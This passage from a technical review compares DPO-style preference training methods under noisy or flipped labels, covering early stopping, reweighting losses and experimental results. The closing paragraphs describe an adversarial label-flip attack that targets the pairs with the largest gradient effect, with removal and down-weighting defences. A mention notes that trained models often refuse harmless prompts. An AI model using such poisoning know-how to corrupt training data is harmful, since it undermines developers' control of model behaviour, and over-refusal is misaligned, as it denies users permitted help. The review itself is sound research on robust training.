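The best stopping point also depends on what the developer wants from the model. In Shi and colleagues' runs, models that assigned a higher likelihood to preferred responses scored better on two tests of factual recall, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Models that assigned a somewhat lower likelihood produced more varied text and tended to do better on open-ended prompts. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best open-ended answers may therefore lose some factual accuracy.

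A developer could also end the run at a chosen KL divergence from the reference model instead of a chosen step. According to Shi and colleagues, Rafailov and others found in 2024 that DPO and similar methods over-optimise at larger KL divergences, much as RLHF does with an explicit reward model. A divergence limit would catch some failures that don't show up in the loss, such as the extra movement in one of Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback settings. But the limit does not depend on the labels, so it restricts learning from correct and incorrect labels alike.

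### Held-out loss is a poor guide

The usual rule in machine learning is to stop when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Barla and colleagues found that this rule works badly for DPO. They trained several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with LoRA and β = 0.1. After each epoch, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against those the model gave before DPO. For every model, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and checkpoints with a higher loss often gave better answers.

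One reason may be that the loss depends on the size of the margins as well as their sign. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs as labelled and every margin has the same size. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when that size is 0.85. If training then raises every margin to 2 without changing any rankings, the loss rises to 0.73, above the 0.69 at the start of training. The model has become overconfident, but its answers may still be improving.

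Wrong labels in the held-out data make this effect stronger. If 20% of the held-out labels in the 100-pair example are also flipped, the held-out loss is lowest when the margin on new pairs is 1.39, the same value at which the shared part levels off. The model reaches that margin at about time 0.5, well before it starts ranking the flipped training pairs as labelled. This would be a good stopping point, but nobody would see it in practice, because the loss has risen by only 0.002 by time 2.4. With clean held-out labels, the loss would still be falling at time 90, because the example leaves out any harm that memorised errors do to similar prompts.

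Figures from Barla and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor the quality of answers during training, although the paper argues that they cannot and that early stopping is therefore not a real option. Generating and judging the AlpacaEval answers for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on one GPU, even with the paper's slower ensemble method, and one epoch of training for a single model took 3.6 hours. A check after every epoch would add about 14% to the training time. The developer would need separate prompts for choosing the checkpoint and for reporting the final result, because picking the best of several noisy scores makes the model look better than it is. Barla and colleagues use the same benchmark to pick each method's best epoch and to compare the methods.

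PEPO is an alternative to stopping early that trains several sets of LoRA weights on separate parts of the data. When generating text, it scores each possible next token by the lowest probability any of the resulting models gives it. With two or three models, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling.

This might also help with wrong labels, since each flipped pair is in the training data of only one model. If that model learns to favour the worse response, the other models can keep that response's probability low. But the same model may also learn to give the better response a low probability, and taking the minimum keeps that mistake. Barla and colleagues did not test PEPO on data with added label flips.

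### Warning signs in the model's own text

Shi and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no preference labels. At each step of generation, they take the ten most likely next tokens and calculate the entropy of their probabilities, which is highest when all ten are equally likely. With DPO and IPO, this entropy rose early in training and later fell, and the answers often started to get worse when the fall began.

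An example with two tokens shows why entropy can rise and then fall during training. Suppose the reference model gives 80% to the token in the preferred response and 20% to an alternative, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. DPO often lowers the likelihood of preferred responses as well as dispreferred ones. If the preferred response's token falls to 50%, entropy rises to 1 bit. If it then falls to 20%, entropy returns to 0.72 bits, but the model now favours a token that isn't in the preferred response. Shi and colleagues interpret the early rise as useful variety and the later fall as a sign that the model has begun to concentrate on the wrong words.

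With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens together lost probability, so the model chose unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer. They therefore suggest watching both entropy and the combined probability of the top ten tokens, and stopping when entropy falls below a threshold. Their evidence for this suggested threshold is that the turning points often coincided.

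The signal doesn't use labels, so errors in a held-out preference set cannot distort it, but it also cannot detect when a model has learned a wrong preference and expresses it fluently. For example, a model that confidently recommends the wrong drug dose may have ordinary entropy. The signal looks better suited to detecting the collapse in likelihood that Fisch and colleagues described than to detecting memorised errors.

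### Length bias and early stopping

Some faults in the labels affect the model early. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied one such fault, a slight preference for longer responses, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. Preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, a difference of 5%, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR, a difference of 8%. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

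A preference for length appears in many pairs at once, so it belongs to the shared part of the margin, which grows first. Stopping early limits how far the model takes it but also cuts short everything else the model would have learned. Park and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that depends on length:

−log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

|y| is the number of tokens in a response and α sets the strength of the correction. When the preferred response is the longer one, the extra term is positive, so the loss is already lower and the pair pushes less. When the preferred response is shorter, the pair pushes harder. Like SimPO's offset, the term shifts the margin without capping it.

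With this correction, models trained at a small β wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO at β = 0.5. They had moved further from the reference model, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. A limit on movement strict enough to keep answers short would have ruled out these better models. The experiments show that a targeted correction for a known bias can be better than a general limit on training, though they did not include added flipped labels.

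A developer who stops training at the highest win rate could also stop too late, because AI judges tend to favour longer answers. The win rate may keep rising as answers get longer, even after their quality has stopped improving. Checking average length alongside the win rate, or using a length-corrected win rate, reduces that risk.

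## Correcting for wrong labels without limiting the margin

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) changes the loss so that the effects of random label flips cancel on average. Unlike the losses with a finite target, it doesn't limit the margin. Other methods give less weight to pairs whose labels look wrong, and most of them don't limit the margin either.

### Making random flips cancel

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for DPO's loss on a pair with margin m. With the label reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−m). For an assumed noise rate ε, the rDPO loss is:

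[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO adds a share of the reversed loss, whereas rDPO subtracts it and then divides by 1 − 2ε.

To see why this works, let m be the margin measured against the correct label, and suppose each label flips with probability ε. A correct label gives the loss above. A flipped label gives the same expression with m and −m exchanged. In the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(m) is:

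[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1

The average is therefore ℓ(m), the DPO loss on the correct label. For example, with ε = 0.2 and m = 1, the rDPO loss is −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a flipped one. Weighted 80 to 20, these average 0.313, which equals ℓ(1).

In this sense, rDPO is unbiased and cDPO is biased. Averaged over the same flips, cDPO's loss is ℓ(m) + 2ε(1 − ε)m, and the extra term lowers the optimal margin. In the earlier case, where 90% of people prefer one response and 20% of labels flip, the optimal margin without flips is 2.20. With flips, it is 1.05 for DPO, 0.59 for cDPO and 2.20 for rDPO.

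### A push that never fades

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the rDPO loss simplifies to:

ℓ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · m

cDPO adds a penalty for each unit of margin, and rDPO adds a bonus. The push on a pair becomes σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which Chowdhury and colleagues also derive. However large the margin grows, the push stays above ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1, 0.33 for ε = 0.2 and 2 for ε = 0.4. Unlike DPO's loss, rDPO's therefore has no lower bound. Under gradient flow with ε = 0.2, a single pair's margin reaches about 31 by time 90, compared with 4.5 under DPO.

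Flipped pairs get the same bonus. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on these pairs than DPO or cDPO does. They argue that the model still moves in the right direction faster on average, because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. This argument holds only for what the pairs have in common, not for margins that the model can set separately for each pair.

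The earlier example of 100 pairs, 20 of them flipped, has both a shared part and separate parts. With ε = 0.2, the bonuses from the 80 clean pairs outweigh those from the flipped pairs and keep driving the shared part up. The separate part of a flipped pair never catches up, so the pair's margin, measured against its label, settles at about −2.7 and the model keeps ranking the pair correctly. Neither DPO nor cDPO achieved this when run to completion. But the shared part grows indefinitely by about 1.3 per unit of time and passes 100 before time 90. This result also depends on ε. If the developer sets ε to 0.1, the model ends up ranking the flipped pairs as labelled, with a margin of about 0.6.

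Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction works for other losses, including IPO and the hinge. Applying it to these two shows that a loss can be robust to noise, have a finite target, or both. The table assumes ε = 0.2 for losses that use it. The shared margin is the margin training reaches when all pairs have the same one, and "none" means there is no finite optimum.

| Loss | Target for a single pair | Shared margin, 20% of labels flipped | Shared margin of the uncorrected loss, clean labels |
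|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 1.39 | none |
| cDPO | 1.39 | 0.75 | none |
| rDPO | none | none | none |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| IPO, corrected | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge, corrected | none | 1 | 1 |

Random flips do not move the optimum where the last two columns agree. This holds for rDPO, which has no target margin, but not for IPO, which has one. Corrected IPO has both a target and an optimum that random flips do not move, but it sets a higher target for every pair, including flipped ones. The ordinary hinge loss also has both properties, but correcting it removes its stopping point.

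A noise-tolerant loss is not necessarily useful. Liang and colleagues note that cDPO becomes noise-tolerant at ε = 0.5. At that setting, its target margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the labels.

### If the assumed noise rate is wrong

rDPO's correction is exact only if ε equals the true flip rate, which Liang and colleagues consider difficult to achieve in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows the rate, and recommend choosing it by cross-validation, which means testing several values on held-out data.

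In the example with a 90% preference, 74% of the recorded labels favour the better response after the flips. Setting ε to 0.1 gives an optimal margin of 1.39 instead of 2.20. At ε = 0.3, the loss has no finite minimum, because the assumed error rate of 30% exceeds the 26% of labels that favour the worse response.

Real disagreement causes the same problem. Suppose people split 80 to 20 over which response is better, and every label is honest. A developer who treats the minority labels as errors and sets ε to 0.2 will train the model towards complete certainty, whereas DPO would have stopped at the correct 80%. A developer could easily make this mistake when each pair has only one label.

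### Variance and the error guarantee

Removing the bias makes the loss noisier. If the model's margin for the better response is m and the flip rate is ε, one flipped label changes DPO's loss by m, cDPO's by (1 − 2ε)m and rDPO's by m/(1 − 2ε). The random variation in rDPO's loss is 1.7 times that in DPO's at a 20% flip rate and five times at 40%, and the same ratios apply to the gradients. A batch with many flipped labels can move the model a long way in the wrong direction.

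More data averages this variation out. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights is, with high probability, at most of the order of:

[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of weights, n is the number of pairs, and γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the margins the model can produce. Setting ε to zero gives the bound for DPO on clean labels, so noise multiplies the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). To reach the same accuracy, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

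The simple form of the guarantee applies to a log-linear policy, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, much like training only the last layer of a language model. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove. The guarantee also requires that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model before any are flipped, and that the flips occur at random at a known rate below one half.

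The training responses also need good coverage. If they never vary in some feature, the labels provide no information about how much that feature should count. With good coverage, the bound on the weights also limits how much expected reward the trained model loses compared with the best model.

Chowdhury and colleagues make another assumption that matters more for margins: both the weights and the features stay within fixed limits, which caps the margin. The rDPO loss itself does not cap the margin, and without a cap it may have no minimum to which a guarantee could apply. The guarantee also weakens as the cap rises. Raising the cap from 2 to 8 lowers γ from about 0.1 to about 0.0003, which makes the bound roughly 300 times larger.

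### Giving less weight to suspect labels

rDPO applies the same correction to every pair. If a developer could tell which labels were probably wrong, reducing their weight would do less damage to the rest.

Qu and colleagues calculate the weight ratio that would correct for label noise in weighted DPO. The ratio is the weight on labels for one response divided by the weight on labels for the other, and the optimal margin for a pair is the log-odds of its recorded labels plus the logarithm of this ratio. To undo the noise, the ratio must equal the true odds divided by the recorded odds. If the true preference for the better response is 90% and the recorded preference is 74%, labels for the better response need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for the worse one.

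Calculating that ratio requires the true preference, which training is supposed to find. ROPO and Dr. DPO instead use the current model's ranking and treat a label as suspect when it disagrees with that ranking.

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines the DPO loss with a second term, σ(−m), which is the probability the model gives to the label being wrong. A parameter α sets how much more this term counts than the DPO loss, and the main experiments use α = 14. The push on a pair is then proportional to:

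σ(−m) · [1 + ασ(m)]

Unlike DPO, ROPO pushes hardest near a margin of zero, and at a margin of −3 it pushes about 40% as hard. The push is positive at every margin, so ROPO has no target margin.

The added term is robust to random label flips at any rate below 50%, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. Its average is lowest when the model is certain of the response most people prefer, and these flips don't change which response that is. But the term also turns a 51–49 preference into certainty. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because it gives softer preferences, which could avoid discrimination against minorities. In the example with a shared margin and 20% flips, minimizing the combined loss gives a margin of 3.8, or 98% confidence, compared with 80% for DPO.

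ROPO also removes pairs, alternating between training and dropping a fixed share of pairs with the largest losses, 20% by default. To recover useful prompts from the dropped pairs, the model writes three new responses to each prompt. ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, labels the original as preferred, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This assumes that the original responses are better than the model's own.

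Liang and colleagues prove that the added term separates flipped pairs from clean ones as long as the model's preference probabilities are within 50 percentage points of their optimum. The optimum for this term is always 0 or 100%, so the condition just means that the model already ranks the pairs correctly. The DPO loss would also separate the pairs in that case, even though DPO had to be within 4 points in their earlier example. For a given model, DPO's loss and ROPO's put the pairs in the same order, because both fall as the margin rises. Any advantage in filtering must come from ROPO training a model that has memorised fewer errors.

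### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), which reduces weights without dropping any pairs. Its loss is:

−β′ log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)]

E is the average over the training pairs, and β′ is a new parameter, separate from DPO's β. The gradient is DPO's with an extra weight on each pair, proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the model's confidence in the label. A smaller β′ more sharply reduces the weight of labels to which the model assigns low probability, and a very large β′ gives ordinary DPO.

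At a shared margin of 3, the 20 flipped pairs supplied 83% of DPO's total push. With Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, they supply 20%, because a flipped pair and a clean one push equally hard in opposite directions. The net push is therefore always towards the majority label, and the shared margin has no finite optimum. Minimising the β′ = 1 loss over a whole dataset is the same as minimising ROPO's added term, since one depends on the average of σ(m) and the other on the average of 1 − σ(m). At β′ = 2, the optimum is finite, at a shared margin of 2.77.

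Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with two pairs whose log-likelihoods, log σ(m), are −0.1 and −1.0. At β′ = 0.1 the weights are about 2 and 0, so the second pair has almost no influence. They assume the second label is flipped, but a correct pair that the model has not yet learned could have the same log-likelihood, and Dr. DPO would give it almost no weight too.

Wu and colleagues' formula uses the reweighting near the original data that makes the labels look most likely. This is not the worst case, although the method's name suggests it and they describe it that way. A worst-case reweighting would give more weight to the pairs that the model fits badly, including the flipped ones.

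This also limits their theoretical guarantee. They state that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a correction that vanishes with more data, is an upper bound on the DPO loss under any distribution close enough to the training data. The unweighted training data count as such a distribution, but in the two-pair example their average DPO loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is only 0.45. Repeating the two pairs many times would make the correction vanish but leave this gap, so the bound fails for the unweighted data. It can hold for the weighting that the method selects, but it doesn't show that this weighting picks out the correct labels.

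### Estimating the flip probability of each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use information about the pair as well as the model's ranking. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each pair its own flip probability ε. If p = σ(m) is the model's confidence in the label, the loss is:

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

When ε is the same for every pair, this is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues upper-bounded to derive cDPO. They rejected this loss in favor of rDPO because its average over label flips differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still at the true preference. If 74% of recorded labels favor one response and ε = 0.2, the true preference is 90%, and the loss is lowest at p = 90%. Unlike rDPO's loss, it is bounded below on every pair, but it still sets no finite target for the margin when ε is below one half.

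A logistic regression estimates ε from the two responses' length, log-probability and implicit reward, using the average and absolute difference of each. The reasoning is that people make more mistakes on long or hard-to-read text. As ε rises towards 0.5, the pair's effect on training shrinks to zero. Above 0.5, FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite label.

The table compares how hard each method pushes at different margins, relative to its own push on a pair with a margin of zero.

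| Method | m = −6 | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.46 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| FA-DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.12 |

FA-DPO's features don't depend on which response the label favours, so swapping the label leaves ε unchanged. The regression can learn that annotators often mislabel pairs of very different lengths, but not that their mistakes favour the longer response, so it is poorly suited to correcting length bias. A long technical pair that an expert labelled correctly also gets the same ε as a similar pair that someone labelled carelessly.

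Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that FA-DPO has the same optimum on noisy data as DPO has on clean data if the flip probabilities are accurate. They also prove that the regression converges quickly to the right flip probabilities if the language model already predicts the true preferences, so each result depends on the other. In practice, they train the language model for a while, then alternate between fitting the regression to it and training it further. If the model starts out wrong about a class of difficult pairs, the regression may give those pairs high flip probabilities, and the next round of training would reinforce the model's mistake.

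### Hard pairs that look like errors

All of these reweighting methods can mistake a rare but correct preference for noise. In the earlier example, ten pairs teach a model to admit uncertainty about drug doses. If most other pairs favour confident answers, the ten pairs may have margins of −3 once the model has learned that pattern. DPO would push nearly twice as hard on them as on a pair with a margin of zero. Dr. DPO would push less than a fifth as hard on them as on a pair with a margin of zero, and ROPO might drop them.

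ROPO adds to this risk by filtering out a fixed share of the pairs. If 10% of the labels are wrong and ROPO drops 20% of the pairs, at least half of the dropped pairs have correct labels. Liang and colleagues list over-filtering as a limitation and suggest adapting the share to the data.

Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight each pair based on the difference between its two implicit rewards and on their sum. The training signal comes from rewording prompts, by translating them into Chinese and back, rather than from agreement with the labels. Good weights should produce a language model whose preference between two responses stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Qu and colleagues prove that learned weights can recover the clean optimum under ideal conditions, but the proof assumes the weights are trained with clean preference labels, while their method uses the rewording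 test instead.

Consistency is also an imperfect sign that a label is correct. A preference for longer answers would stay the same after translation, but a correct preference that depends on one precise word in the prompt might change.

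## What experiments with deliberately flipped labels show

Flipping labels on purpose lets researchers compare training methods at a known level of added noise. In these comparisons, cDPO and IPO have mostly scored about the same as plain DPO or lower. The larger gains have come from methods that set no fixed target for every pair. But the experiments also change how strongly each method updates the model, so they are weaker evidence about targets than they appear to be.

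### An early test with 40% of labels flipped

In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues compared five losses on a task whose answers are easy to score. GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, had to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset with positive sentiment, given the first 20 tokens of each. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. The training set had 10,000 pairs, each with a reward gap above 0.1, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random. Each run lasted 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

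The table shows the mean reward of the generated reviews. The last column gives the calculated margin at which each loss would settle if all pairs had the same margin, assuming that cDPO used the true flip rate of 0.4.

| Method | Reward, step 200 | Reward, step 400 | Reward, step 1,000 | Shared margin, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
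| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| SLiC (hinge) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | none |

The final rewards follow the order of the shared margins, apart from the near-tie between cDPO and IPO. This suggests that cDPO and IPO did worse than DPO because they limited how much the model learned from the correct labels. Every pair concerned the same preference, for positive reviews, and 60% correct labels were enough to learn it. If that explanation is right, a smaller β would have helped DPO, cDPO and IPO, because the same margin would have allowed a larger change in the model. The hinge loss also has a finite target, but random flips don't lower its shared margin, and it scored slightly higher than DPO.

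DPO's reward was highest at step 200, then fell to 0.72 and recovered to 0.88. Chance variation within a run may therefore be larger than most of the gaps between methods, which makes the early peak weak evidence for early stopping. Memorised errors are unlikely to have caused the fall, because by step 400 the model had trained on 6,400 pairs, less than one full pass.

Label smoothing helped in RLHF, although it made DPO worse. Chowdhury and colleagues trained separate reward models on the same flipped labels and then ran reinforcement learning. The final reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the correction used in rDPO.

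### Random flips in larger models

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison in *CompassDPO*, because it includes DPO, cDPO, IPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO under the same basic settings. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 27,000 training pairs, and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. Every method used β = 0.1, the same learning rate and one epoch.

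GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset and chose the safer one in each pair. A classifier, MD-Judge, counted unsafe answers. Before preference training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and gave unsafe answers to 73.3% of prompts.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe answers, 0% flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
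| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

The win rates of cDPO and IPO stayed within 1.5 points of DPO's at every flip rate. With 2,989 test comparisons, each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference between the methods. The safety results are also inconclusive. For models trained on the original labels, MD-Judge flagged more unsafe answers from cDPO than from DPO, while a second classifier, from Nvidia, flagged fewer (16.9% against 19.2%).

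Liu and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to flipped labels, and cDPO and rDPO as slowing the decline, but their win rates don't show this clearly. When the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, DPO's win rate fell by 2.4 points, cDPO's by 2.6, IPO's by 3.0 and rDPO's by 3.6. CompassDPO lost the most, at 4.8 points, but its initial gain over the untrained model was also much larger. It kept about three quarters of that gain, and Dr. DPO kept a similar share of its own. DPO initially gained only four points and kept about 40% of them.

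CompassDPO uses the model's margins to find suspect labels. After the first 30% of training, it takes the few pairs in each batch whose margins most strongly contradict their labels and mixes in some of the loss for the reversed label. cDPO does the same to every pair, so this part resembles cDPO with ε set to zero for most pairs. CompassDPO also reduces the influence of pairs with the highest losses. Each part alone improved on DPO, and reducing the influence of high-loss pairs helped more.

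In a run with Llama-3.2-3B on the original labels, the mixing step affected 1,469 training pairs. A separate reward model ranked the rejected response above the chosen one in 1,328 of them (90%). That is some evidence that the method selects doubtful labels, although a reward model can make the same mistakes as the model being trained.

*Learning Where It Matters* also compares methods on randomly flipped labels, but doesn't include cDPO or IPO. Its method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), slightly shifts the model's parameters to lower the average margin of a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. With 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Mistral-7B had a length-corrected win rate of 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with GAPO, 27.4% with Dr. DPO and 25.1% with SimPO.

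Before any labels were flipped, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. Flipping labels reduced GAPO's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7, so on this measure it was better overall but no more resistant to noise. On raw win rates, however, GAPO lost less than SimPO (8.8 points compared with 10.2), and Dr. DPO ranked below SimPO instead of above it. GAPO's lead of 0.4 points over Dr. DPO is smaller than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was 0.7 points for GAPO on unflipped labels.

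GAPO also separates errors from correct labels only weakly. By the end of the first epoch, just 30% of the pairs in its lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

### The same losses without added flips

Dr. DPO's lead over DPO in the safety experiment was 13 points before any labels were flipped, so most of it has nothing to do with the added noise. Liu and colleagues also trained three larger models on the original labels, with these win rates:

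| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.9% | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| DPO | 73.7% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| cDPO | 72.9% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| IPO | 72.7% | 70.2% | 74.0% |
| rDPO | 81.3% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 83.8% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| CompassDPO | 85.5% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

IPO was again close to DPO, and cDPO was eight to ten points worse on the two largest models. On all three models, cDPO's unsafe-answer rate, as measured by MD-Judge, was also 11 to 14 percentage points higher than DPO's. The same pattern held on average across four other safety benchmarks.

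rDPO's results help explain why. One estimate mentioned earlier puts the noise in PKU-SafeRLHF at only 1.4%. Correcting for flips should make little difference at that rate, yet rDPO beat DPO by 7 to 13 points. Its extra push on every pair is the more likely reason. If so, one epoch of DPO at this learning rate had not moved the models far enough, and cDPO's weaker push made that worse.

But training DPO for longer might not have closed the gap. In a three-epoch DPO run on Pythia-2.8B, Liu and colleagues found that the margin and preference accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or declined, and that a small number of pairs contributed a growing share of each update. They did the run to study the gradients and did not report how safe the resulting answers were.

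The safety measures also favour models that have moved far from their starting point. A model that refuses every request gives no unsafe answers and will often win a comparison judged only on safety. On harmless but difficult prompts, all the trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B often refused. CompassDPO refused more often than DPO, and Dr. DPO more often still. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels and judged helpfulness, Dr. DPO led DPO by only 80.8% to 78.1%. A limit on improvement may therefore look worse in safety training than it would elsewhere.

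IPO did worse than DPO in general chat. *Learning Where It Matters* compares the two methods on four models trained on UltraFeedback without added flips. IPO had a lower length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four: 20.3% against 26.8% for Mistral-7B, 14.4% against 18.2% for base Llama-3-8B, 35.6% against 40.3% for instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, and 62.6% against 70.4% for Gemma-2-9B. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, IPO was ahead on the base Llama model, about level on Mistral, and behind on the other two.

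Chowdhury and colleagues tested cDPO on HH-RLHF without flipping any labels, though errors and minority opinions may already account for up to a quarter of them. They measured how much each method raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. With GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 22.2% for DPO, 18.3% for cDPO and 24.3% for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B, it was 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. The existing noise alone was evidently not enough for cDPO's target to improve on DPO.

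The LLaMA results from Cho and colleagues remain the clearest exception. In those experiments, DPO made the answers much worse than before training, and a low enough target prevented most of the damage. In every test described here without added flips, DPO improved the model, so there was no overall decline for a target to prevent.

### Errors that share a direction

Random flips are an easy case because they tend to cancel out. *Learning Where It Matters* compares them with flips that depend on length and teach the model that shorter responses are better. The table shows preference accuracy for Pythia-2.8B trained on HH-RLHF.

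| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
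| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

When 10% of labels were flipped, DPO's accuracy fell by one point if the flips were random and by nearly 12 points if they depended on length. Gao and colleagues had found that three types of noise did similar damage, but none of those types consistently favoured one kind of response.

The direction of the flips matters because flips that all favor the shorter response make length predict the label. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. If 10% of all labels flip, always from the longer response to the shorter one, the shorter response wins 60% of the comparisons. If 40% flip, it wins 90%. A model can then match 90% of the training labels by always preferring the shorter response, even though this rule matches only half of the original labels. DPO and GAPO both ended near that level, at 52.0%.

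Dr. DPO did well at first but did worse than DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped. Once the model has learned to favour shorter responses, correct labels that favour longer ones look like errors. Dr. DPO gives those labels less weight, whereas DPO gives them more. Reducing the weight of apparent errors protects Dr. DPO from isolated mistakes, but makes the problem worse when many labels share the same mistake.

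The study did not test cDPO or IPO on these flips, but the simple example shows how cDPO would behave. If 90% of labels favour the shorter response and all pairs share one margin, DPO becomes 90% confident in it, while cDPO with ε = 0.1 becomes 82% confident. The lower target weakens the bias but leaves the ranking unchanged, so preference accuracy would be the same. Any benefit would have to appear in the generated answers, and the lower target would also weaken correct preferences.

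Fisch and colleagues included IPO in a test of biased labels. They varied the share of TL;DR training pairs in which the longer summary was preferred, and scored the trained models with a separate reward model. When longer summaries were preferred in half of the pairs or fewer, distillation from several reward models did significantly better than both DPO and IPO. When longer summaries were preferred in most pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. IPO's single target did not protect against the bias as well as distillation's targets, which are also finite but differ between pairs.

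An attacker can choose flips that do even more damage. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained a linear model on fixed text features from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 training labels. They measured damage by the KL divergence from a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, so lower is better.

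In a linear model, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two responses' features differ. When an attack targeted the pairs where this effect is largest, plain DPO ended at a divergence of 0.155. Removing the 48,000 pairs with the largest potential effect before training cut this to 0.018, and reducing their weight instead cut it to 0.064. This test favoured removal, because if the attacker flips exactly the pairs with the largest effect, removing the same number of them gets rid of every wrong label.

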